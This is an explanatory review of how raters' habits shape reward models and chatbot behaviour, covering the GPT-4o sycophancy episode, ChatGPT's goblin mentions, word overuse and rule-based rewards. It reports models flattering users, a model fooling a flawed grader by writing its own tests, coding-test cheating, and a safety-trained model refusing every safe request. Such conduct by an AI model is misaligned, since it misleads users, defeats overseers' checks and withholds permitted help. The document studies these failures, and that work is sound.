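If strain affects 20 per cent of judgments and raises a reply's chance of winning in those judgments by 15 percentage points, a reply that would have won 50 per cent of the time overall wins 53 per cent. The shift is the same however many raters take part.

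Shared conditions could also make a workforce less informative than the same number of independent raters. If raters work in groups of n and their answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent raters is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 would be equivalent to about 48 independent raters. These values are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

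A direct test would require each rater's judgments in order and a record of what that person had seen beforehand. Companies rarely release such data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot on three publicly available versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, to see whether preference training changes how it responds to distress. They acknowledge that the pilot could not show that the raters' state caused any change.

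### Keeping each rater's labels

The main response to these problems is to keep every rater's labels instead of reducing them to a majority vote. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that how developers combine labels determines which interpretations a model can still learn from.

Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately from that person's other ratings than from the group's averages. They gave the model one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points on the 100-point scale. With everyone's average ratings as examples, the error was 25.4, only slightly lower than the 26.3 with no examples.

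This result comes from one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues used, so it also bears on the claim that many responses are not preferences. A person's ratings helped predict their other ratings, which would be unlikely if most ratings were noise. Part of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, since some may give higher numbers to everything. An error of nearly 20 points also leaves much unexplained.

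Recording raters' backgrounds is a poor substitute for keeping their answers. Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9 per cent when they allowed traits to interact. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, but this is little help in predicting how a particular person will rate a particular prompt.

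Developers also need a training method that uses the extra labels. When Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on every rater's answer, the models were still no better than guessing at recognising disputed pairs. A model that predicts both the average score for each reply and how widely raters' scores will vary did better. On MultiPref, it scored 0.62 at recognising disputes, compared with 0.46 for a standard model trained on majority labels, and it predicted raters' choices about as well. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, keeping conflicting ratings reduced toxic output more than majority voting did, which suggests that the extra labels can also improve the chatbot itself.

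Whether to preserve a disagreement depends partly on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three conceptions of that role: extension, evidence and authority. A developer who wants raters to apply the company's own standards has reason to resolve a split by clarifying the instructions. If the raters are meant to represent the public, the developer may need to know about the split.

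We can't always tell from the labels alone why annotators disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines hate speech labels from three annotators per post. If two call a post hateful and the third does not, the third may have a different threshold for hate speech or may have misread the post, and three labels are too few to tell which.

PluriHarms has 100 ratings per prompt, but all the raters lived in the United States and worked in English. If they shared an assumption about what counts as harmful, their labels would all reflect it. To find such an assumption, a developer could give the same prompts to people in other countries, or interview raters about how they understood the question, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest.

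## How does a rater's habit become something a model pursues?

A rater's habit can gain or lose influence when developers combine many raters' answers into one score, when they train the policy to earn high scores, and when users ask questions no rater saw.

### One score for many raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the convention the rater follows. In its example, an imaginary chatbot advises US students on college admissions. Most of the students who rate its replies come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The reward model receives the replies and the choices but not the students' incomes, so it gives lower scores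 to replies about the grant. The chatbot then mentions the grant less often, even to students who need it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An output's Borda count is its average chance of beating an alternative:

Borda count of A = average of P(A preferred to B) over the alternatives B

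*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reward model's scores rank outputs by how often raters chose them, on average, over the alternatives. Training adjusts each output's score until no further change improves the fit to the raters' choices. At that point, the average win rate that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for an output equals its average win rate in the data, because if the prediction were too low, raising the score would improve the fit. Against the same opponents, a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must put the outputs in the same order as their actual average win rates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any output any score, and neither assumption holds for real reward models.

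Suppose a chatbot can answer a question briefly (X), at medium length (Y) or at great length (Z). Fifty-five per cent of the raters like brevity and rank the replies X, Y, Z. The other 45 per cent want some detail and rank them Y, Z, X.

| Reply | Chance of beating X | Chance of beating Y | Chance of beating Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (short) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Y (medium) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
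| Z (long) | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

Y has the highest total and ranks first, even though most raters prefer X to either of the other replies. If raters see each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put Y about half a point above X. The reward model then predicts that raters will prefer Y to X 63 per cent of the time, but they do so only 45 per cent of the time.

If the developer never shows raters the long reply, X beats Y 55 per cent of the time and ranks first. The reward model now favours short replies, although the raters and their conventions have not changed.

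The same reversal can happen when Z is included but rare. Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem allows some replies to come up more often than others. Under it, Y ranks first in this example if Z makes up more than a tenth of the replies drawn for comparison, and X ranks first if Z makes up less. Z's share may be accidental, because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as duplicates.

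The choice of outputs to compare is therefore itself a convention, and preference data rarely reveal it. Each record shows which replies a rater compared, but not why the developer chose them or which other replies the rater might have seen.

Which reply ranks first also depends on how developers combine votes. If they keep only the majority's choice for each pair before training, the reward model ranks replies by their number of pairwise wins, and X comes first with two. Nash learning from human feedback, which uses win rates directly instead of converting them to scores, would also choose X in its ideal form. Borda count isn't clearly worse than these alternatives, since no rater in the example ranks Y last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours replies few people object to, which critics regard as a bias towards blandness.

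Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone who likes brevity claimed to prefer the long reply to the medium one, Y's total would fall to 0.90 and X would win.

### Predicting a range of scores

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each output. In one version, each output has a mean score μ and a variance σ², which measures how widely its scores spread. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is:

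P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

Like the logistic function, Φ turns any number into a probability. A larger variance moves the prediction closer to 50 per cent. A second version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's preference data, in which some comparisons are about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. They did not tell the reward model which criterion applied to which comparison, so they knew the combined data contained hidden context. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs rather than the spread within each output's range. With the first version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 0.53 for the two together. The drop shows that the method can detect mixed criteria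 without a record of which rater used which.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested whether the ranges could help prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, the reward models scored a safe reply and a harmful one.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
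| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (fixed scores), using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (fixed scores), using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last row, the researchers scored each reply at the first percentile, near the bottom of its range. A helpful but harmful reply does badly on this measure because it scores low on one of the two criteria. The improvement came from this cautious scoring. When the researchers used the mean instead, the distributional model preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard model did. The figures describe only the reward models, which Siththaranjan and colleagues did not use to train a chatbot.

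A developer can't tell from a wide range of scores whether the raters followed two conventions or were careless. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about the work, the speaker describes detection as the method's main use and advises developers to look more closely at their data when the variance is high. But detection depends on raters disagreeing, so the method would miss a convention they all share.

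Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no training method can always determine from comparisons alone which output is worth most to raters on average, even with unlimited data, because a choice does not show how much the rater cares. Distributional preference learning faces the same limit, and the researchers do not establish when its estimated ranges will be accurate.

### From a slight preference to a common habit

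In the last step of RLHF, developers look for the policy π that maximises:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log(π(reply) / π₀(reply)) over the new policy's replies.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from reply B to reply A. For each unit of probability moved, the average reward rises by r(A) − r(B), and the penalty rises by:

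β × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

At the optimum, the two must be equal, because otherwise a small shift in one direction would still bring an improvement. Rearranging gives:

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The same holds for every pair of replies, so the optimal probability of each reply is proportional to π₀(reply) × exp(r(reply) / β). Because of the exponential, small differences in reward can have large effects on these probabilities.

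Suppose a model opens 1 per cent of its replies with a compliment. When two replies are otherwise identical, raters prefer the one with the compliment 55 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.05, the gap divided by β is about 4, and exp(4) is about 55. The odds of a compliment rise about 55-fold, from 1:99 to roughly 55:99, so compliments now open about 36 per cent of replies, even though raters preferred them only slightly more often than not.

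The result depends heavily on both numbers, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| How often raters favour the habit | Final frequency at β = 0.2 | Final frequency at β = 0.1 | Final frequency at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 55% | 2.7% | 7% | 36% |
| 60% | 7% | 37% | 97% |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace their hypothetical effect of strain on raters through the same steps. In their earlier example, strain raised a reply's chance of winning from 50 to 53 per cent. At β = 0.05, that would be enough to take a habit from 1 per cent of the model's replies to 10 per cent.

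These figures assume that the reward model learns the gap exactly, that replies with and without the habit are otherwise equally good, and that training reaches the optimum. The effect would be smaller if the reward model learned only part of the gap, if replies with the habit tended to be worse in other ways, or if training stopped early. A habit that the starting model almost never shows may also stay rare, because training can only reinforce replies that the model produces.

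The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying all rewards by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. A developer who doubles the reward scale for unrelated reasons would therefore raise the 7 per cent in the middle of the table to 36 per cent.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) extends the analysis to replies that differ in many ways. A behaviour then becomes more common if exp(r/β) is higher on average among replies that show it than among those that don't. The exponential gives so much weight to high scores that a few very high-scoring replies can make a behaviour more common, even if replies showing it usually score worse.

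They tested part of this account on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more replies made the chosen reply more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the rest.

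The experiment supports the link between reward and behaviour. It doesn't show that raters caused the tilt, because Shapira and colleagues started from finished reward models. Buyl and colleagues found that a tilt in a reward model doesn't always carry over to the policy.

### Beyond the situations that raters saw

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same network for every prompt. Training that makes a habit more common in one setting can therefore make it more common in others, and the training data may not show where the habit should stop. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread beyond the personality setting where training had rewarded them.

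Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on this kind of spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small language models on examples of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message). They trained a separate copy for each combination of model, behaviour and prompt, 120 in all. After training on the goblin examples with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", a version of Llama mentioned goblins in 60 per cent of its replies under that prompt and 51 per cent under others. With some more distinctive training prompts, the habit mostly appeared only under the prompt used in training.

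Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona changes the default, so the new behaviour appears everywhere. To measure similarity, they compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no special prompt. The greater the difference before training, the less the behaviour spread, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models tested.

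They also changed the closeness directly. They first trained a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt the way it would by default, then taught it under that prompt to cheat on coding tasks by passing the visible tests without solving the problem. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under others. Adding that step eliminated the difference. This is better evidence than the correlations, though "persona" remains a label for a pattern in the model's activity.

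A further experiment used reinforcement learning on programming problems with a flawed grader, which the model could fool by writing its own test. Nobody showed the model how to do this. By the end of training, it fooled the grader in about 50 per cent of its answers under the training prompt and 54 per cent under a prompt that forbade this. Adding a penalty for changes in the model's default behaviour cut the rate to 0.2 per cent or less under every prompt and largely kept the gains in accuracy. An ordinary penalty with a weight of 0.05 also stopped the cheating, but it prevented most of the improvement. In this setting, the value of β from the compliment example allowed little change of any kind.

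How far a behaviour spreads also depends on the behaviour. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on either sycophantic or unsafe answers to questions from one field, such as medicine, then measured how often the behaviour appeared in other fields. Sycophancy was about as common in new fields as in the training field, while unsafe advice carried over less fully.

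For any two fields, the rates followed nearly the same curve across models and training settings. Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread mainly by weakening the behaviour everywhere. Restricting training to the last few layers worked better for unsafe advice but made little difference for sycophancy.

Training can also change behaviours that it did not target. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) used prompts, examples or rewards to strengthen one of 24 traits at a time in three models. The other traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the target. Some links were unexpected. For example, training on examples of cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The shifts were also hard to predict. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 correlated at most 0.35 with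 the results of training on examples, compared with 0.71 for repeating the training on other models.

Training on a narrow habit can therefore change a model's behaviour broadly, but it may not. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century. By contrast, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating at coding tasks scored zero on the paper's main measure of broader misbehaviour. Most of these experiments used examples chosen to display a behaviour strongly. A convention that tips 55 per cent of comparisons is a much weaker signal and may spread less.

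### A habit or a goal?

A behaviour that appears in many situations may be a response to cues those situations share rather than a goal in the strong sense. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They attribute such errors to accidental patterns in the training data, which lead a model to link a behaviour, such as contradicting the user, to the wording or format of a question. Using Tülu 3, an open model whose training data are public, they traced several failures to such patterns.

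Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by whether the action depends on its outcome. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes habitual behaviour as relatively insensitive to the value of what it achieves. In the standard test, outcome devaluation, researchers train an action that earns some outcome, then make the outcome worthless and see whether the action continues, as a habit would, or stops, as a goal-directed action would.

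*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) explains how to adapt the test for AI agents. After training, the experimenter either sets the reward for the outcome to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome no longer has value. Suppose raters' preferences have taught a chatbot to add web links to its answers. An experimenter could tell it that the user has no internet access and see whether the links disappear. If they did, the chatbot might have been adding them to help the user check its claims, or it might just be good at following hints. The paper likewise notes that many mechanisms can solve such simple tasks, so researchers also need to intervene on the agent's internal workings.

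Associations from earlier training can look like goals too. In the grid-navigation study described earlier, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the researchers added a key that opened nothing. The key influenced the agent's route even though the prompt had given the agent a different goal. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

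Evidence of a goal is more persuasive when agents make consistent choices in situations their training never covered. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze, some on one object and others on two in succession. The researchers then put each agent in new mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

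Training did not require these choices to be consistent, but they largely were. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score, with the same formula that reward models use for raters' choices. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents tended to pursue objects that shared a feature with the one they had trained on, especially its shape. Agents trained on two objects still favoured features of the first, even when the second lacked them.

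An agent that finds its way to a cross through an unfamiliar maze is doing more than repeating a fixed sequence of moves. But it might be reacting to whatever looks like a cross, without representing the outcome of reaching one. Brown and Young's scores measure the agent's choices rather than its internal workings.

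## Which chatbot habits have been traced to their training feedback?

Outsiders rarely see the feedback that shaped a commercial chatbot, so they depend on what companies publish and what their staff leak. The most complete account so far concerns a chatbot's habit of mentioning goblins.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases did not seem alarming until mentions rose again with GPT-5.4.

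Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were in responses to users who had chosen its "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI's system prompt described as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses.

A prompt that asks for playful language could explain some of this, but mentions had also been increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI looked at the training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the outputs with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

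OpenAI does not say that a human rater preferred goblins, or explain how it built the reward. People may have compared replies, or a model may have graded them against a description of the personality. It is also unclear whether the reward favoured goblins themselves or playfulness in general, since a reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI's list of the steps that spread the habit starts with a reward for playful style, then adds that some of the rewarded examples contained a tic. Replacing each goblin with a duller noun and rescoring the reply would help to show which of the two the reward favoured.

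The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. The habit can still be much more common under one prompt, because a rise from 10 to 20 per cent of replies is the same in relative terms as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found a large gap when they taught a small model the goblin habit under a prompt for a playful mentor. The habit was about 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others.

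Training on reused model outputs probably spread the goblin habit further. Developers often use a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the habit directly. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

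OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex never to talk about such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

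There is good evidence that the reward changed the model, since the reward favoured the words and mentions of them rose while it was in use. This evidence falls short of an experiment because OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained without the reward. It is not known whether any annotator followed a goblin convention. OpenAI found an unspecified preference inside a reward signal, which is a hidden objective in the weak sense.

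The only evidence for the strong sense is an anecdote. The Decoder reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin, though it may just have been a badly drawn unicorn.

### "Delve" and other overused words

Outside researchers have studied older complaints about the word "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. "Delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. They identified 21 words, including "intricate" and "underscore", whose use had spiked for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human scientists did.

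Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different countries, and found no sign that they were especially common in any variety of English. This result does not support the popular explanation that the words come from the raters' own English. Willison (2024) summarises the case for that explanation, citing the journalist Alex Hern's point that companies often outsource annotation to countries such as Nigeria, where formal writing has a slightly different vocabulary.

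That check is weak because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. "Delve" occurs once or twice per million words in Wikipedia and in news text, so a sample that small can't show whether people in one country use it twice as often as people elsewhere. Another problem with the theory is that the favourite words change between models. "Delves" fell from 183 uses per million words in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts to 23 in GPT-4o-mini's, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. Raters' dialect would not explain that unless the raters had changed too.

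In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested more directly whether human feedback is responsible for word overuse. They compared two versions of Llama 3.2, an open language model from Meta. The Base version has learned only to continue text, while the Instruct version was then trained further, including on human preferences. Both received the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and wrote the rest.

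| Word | Uses per million words, Base | Uses per million words, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used all but one of them more often than the scientists did in the real second halves of the abstracts. "Radar" is probably among the 814 by accident, because several of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct stayed on the subject.

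The researchers then tested whether raters like these words. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and chose 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of the words and the other with few. They left out versions with "delve" and other well-known examples. To approximate the workforce that AI companies hire, they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90 per cent of them in Africa. Nearly half failed the quality checks, which left 4,039 ratings.

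Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4 per cent of the time. On a simple test, a result this far from an even split would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01), but that test treats all the ratings as independent, and each participant gave about 19 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. They report that its estimate, 0.524, differs significantly from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 0.5. The estimate's standard error works out at about 0.016, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

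"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, fits the explanation worst. When the version with more of the words included "nuanced", participants chose that version only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stuck out. In their first study, 201 people in India judged abstracts with and without the 21 words. Participants similarly disliked abstracts with "delve" in the opening sentence, but showed no significant preference for or against the other words.

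Even a real preference of 52 per cent would not easily explain the size of the change. Instruct used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as Base, but in the previous section's RLHF calculation, a 52 per cent preference made a habit at most about five times as common.

Supervised fine-tuning may matter more than preference training, which usually follows it. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models to pick a word, and 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh then tested three families of open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. The largest shift towards the common answers came with supervised fine-tuning, and later stages changed little. One-word answers are very different from scientific prose, but the result shows why comparing Base with Instruct can't isolate the effect of human feedback. Annotators' own conventions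 may still play a part, since people write some of the fine-tuning examples.

The evidence on other stylistic habits has the same gap. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the overuse of "not X but Y" constructions mainly to RLHF, but acknowledges that this extrapolates from Juzek and Ward's work on single words. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1, 9.09 from Claude Opus 4.6 and none from Meta's Llama models, and concludes that RLHF determines how often a model uses them. But those companies' models differ in much more than their human feedback. Comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 8B is more informative. The Base version used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the Instruct version used none. Later training can evidently remove a habit as well as add one, though several training stages separate these two versions as well.

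Llama's later training clearly changed its vocabulary, but there is only modest evidence that raters prefer the same words, and nobody has shown that this preference caused the change. There is even less evidence for the explanation by nationality, because all the participants in the 2025 study came from the Global South and there was no group from elsewhere to compare them with. Juzek and Ward also consider the raters' age, and the possibility that people skimming unfamiliar text treat certain words as a sign of quality. They did not look for a goal in the model in either of their studies.

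### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. By 28 April, the company had begun to restore the previous version. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. The model update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

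People who click those buttons act as annotators, but they work without instructions. A thumbs-up might mean that an answer was correct or that it was pleasant to read. OpenAI says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, but it does not say how often. It is plausible that ChatGPT's users share a habit of rewarding agreement, especially since Shapira and colleagues found a similar bias towards agreement in some public reward models, but OpenAI has not published any measurement of this habit among its users.

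OpenAI's two accounts also differ on how new the signal was. The first described thumbs feedback as part of how the company teaches its models to apply its principles. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the second to mean that OpenAI had never before added a reward based on thumbs data, and he said it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all. The update may have changed the form and weight of the user feedback signal rather than introducing it.

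The update plainly changed the model's behaviour, but OpenAI's explanation of why is an "early assessment". The update combined several changes, including new ways of handling memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI reversed them all together, so the return to normal can't show which of them mattered. Testing the update without the thumbs signal would have been more informative, but OpenAI reports no such test.

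Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had indicated that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test to measure sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discourages it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. But those user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had used in training, so a bias towards agreeable answers would have improved results in both training and the trials.

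OpenAI writes that the model "aimed to please the user", which, taken literally, would be a goal in the strong sense. But the company describes only what the model did and reports no test that could distinguish a goal from a habit.

### xAI's instructions to its tutors

Journalists have seen some of the instructions given to raters at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but no one has published a measurement of their effect. Business Insider's February 2025 report *Inside Grok's war on woke* draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. New annotators, whom xAI calls tutors, had to read a document with ten principles for rating answers by Grok, the company's chatbot. The principles included "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge".

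In one of the document's worked examples, a user asks whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok answers yes, then adds that racism is often systemic and that its impact may differ for marginalised groups. xAI rated this a violation of its principles, saying that the word "however" undermined what should have been "a hard yes". Parmar and colleagues found that crowdworkers copy patterns from the examples in their instructions, so a tutor might start to mark down qualified answers on other subjects too.

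Even instructions this detailed don't settle every case. In an example about US border policy, xAI faulted Grok for failing to give different viewpoints equal value. Elsewhere it warned tutors against answers that say both sides have merit "when, in fact, they do not". Tutors have to decide which rule applies to each question, and those with different politics may well decide differently.

Four workers told Business Insider that xAI's training appeared to heavily prioritise right-wing beliefs, and one of them thought the company screened out left-leaning tutors. Another, who had worked in the industry before, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

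The report is good evidence that xAI gave its tutors private written conventions on political questions. It is weaker evidence about how tutors rated Grok's answers, because the journalists describe the instructions and the workers' impressions but give no figures on the ratings. They also report no comparison of Grok's answers before and after training on those ratings, so the effect on the model remains unmeasured and there is no basis for saying that Grok has a political goal.

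Grok's later behaviour does not show whether training feedback shaped its answers. In July 2025, it posted antisemitic comments on X and invoked Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had just changed Grok's public system prompt to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". A new system prompt can change a chatbot's answers immediately, without any new ratings. Grok had also been trained partly on posts on X, which could have had a similar effect.

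It has probably become harder to find out how tutors applied the document. xAI laid off at least 500 people from its annotation team in September 2025, according to Business Recorder's *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). When asked for comment, the company referred to a post about its hiring.

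## Do rubrics and AI raters remove unwritten conventions?

xAI's tutors had detailed instructions and still had to decide which rule applied to which answer. A developer can leave raters less to decide by breaking the instructions into a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an output. Developers can also hand the grading to an AI rater, a model that judges outputs in place of a person.

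### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues developed an early version of this approach, rule-based rewards, partly in response to problems such as the hotline rankings. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

The method starts from propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "Response contains a short apology". Rules then sort combinations of propositions into ideal, less good and unacceptable. If a user asks for help with a violent crime, the ideal reply apologises briefly and declines without judging the user. A judgmental refusal is less good, and a reply that complies is unacceptable. If the request is harmless, refusing is unacceptable.

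A grader model reads each reply and estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true. The reward adds these probabilities, each with a weight w, to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Mu and colleagues had a model write four replies, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then fitted the weights so that better replies received higher total rewards. People labeled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's prompts.

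The researchers compared the result with a model trained on safety ratings from human annotators, who had detailed scoring guidelines and months of practice. Members of the research team then judged the models' replies without knowing which model had written each one.

| Safety training | Replies with no unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
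| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score, which is higher for rule-based rewards (97.1) than for human ratings (91.7). But giving both columns equal importance, as F1 does, is itself a choice. The model trained with rule-based rewards gave 2.7 percentage points more unsafe replies and 12.3 points fewer needless refusals. Anyone who considers a point of unsafe replies more than about four and a half times as bad as a point of needless refusals should prefer the model trained on human ratings.

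That model's caution came partly from a gap in the data. After its first round of training, it refused every safe request in the test set, although nobody had asked for this behavior. The researchers found that the annotators' comparisons included too few cases where a refusal of a safe request ranked low, and they had to correct the data.

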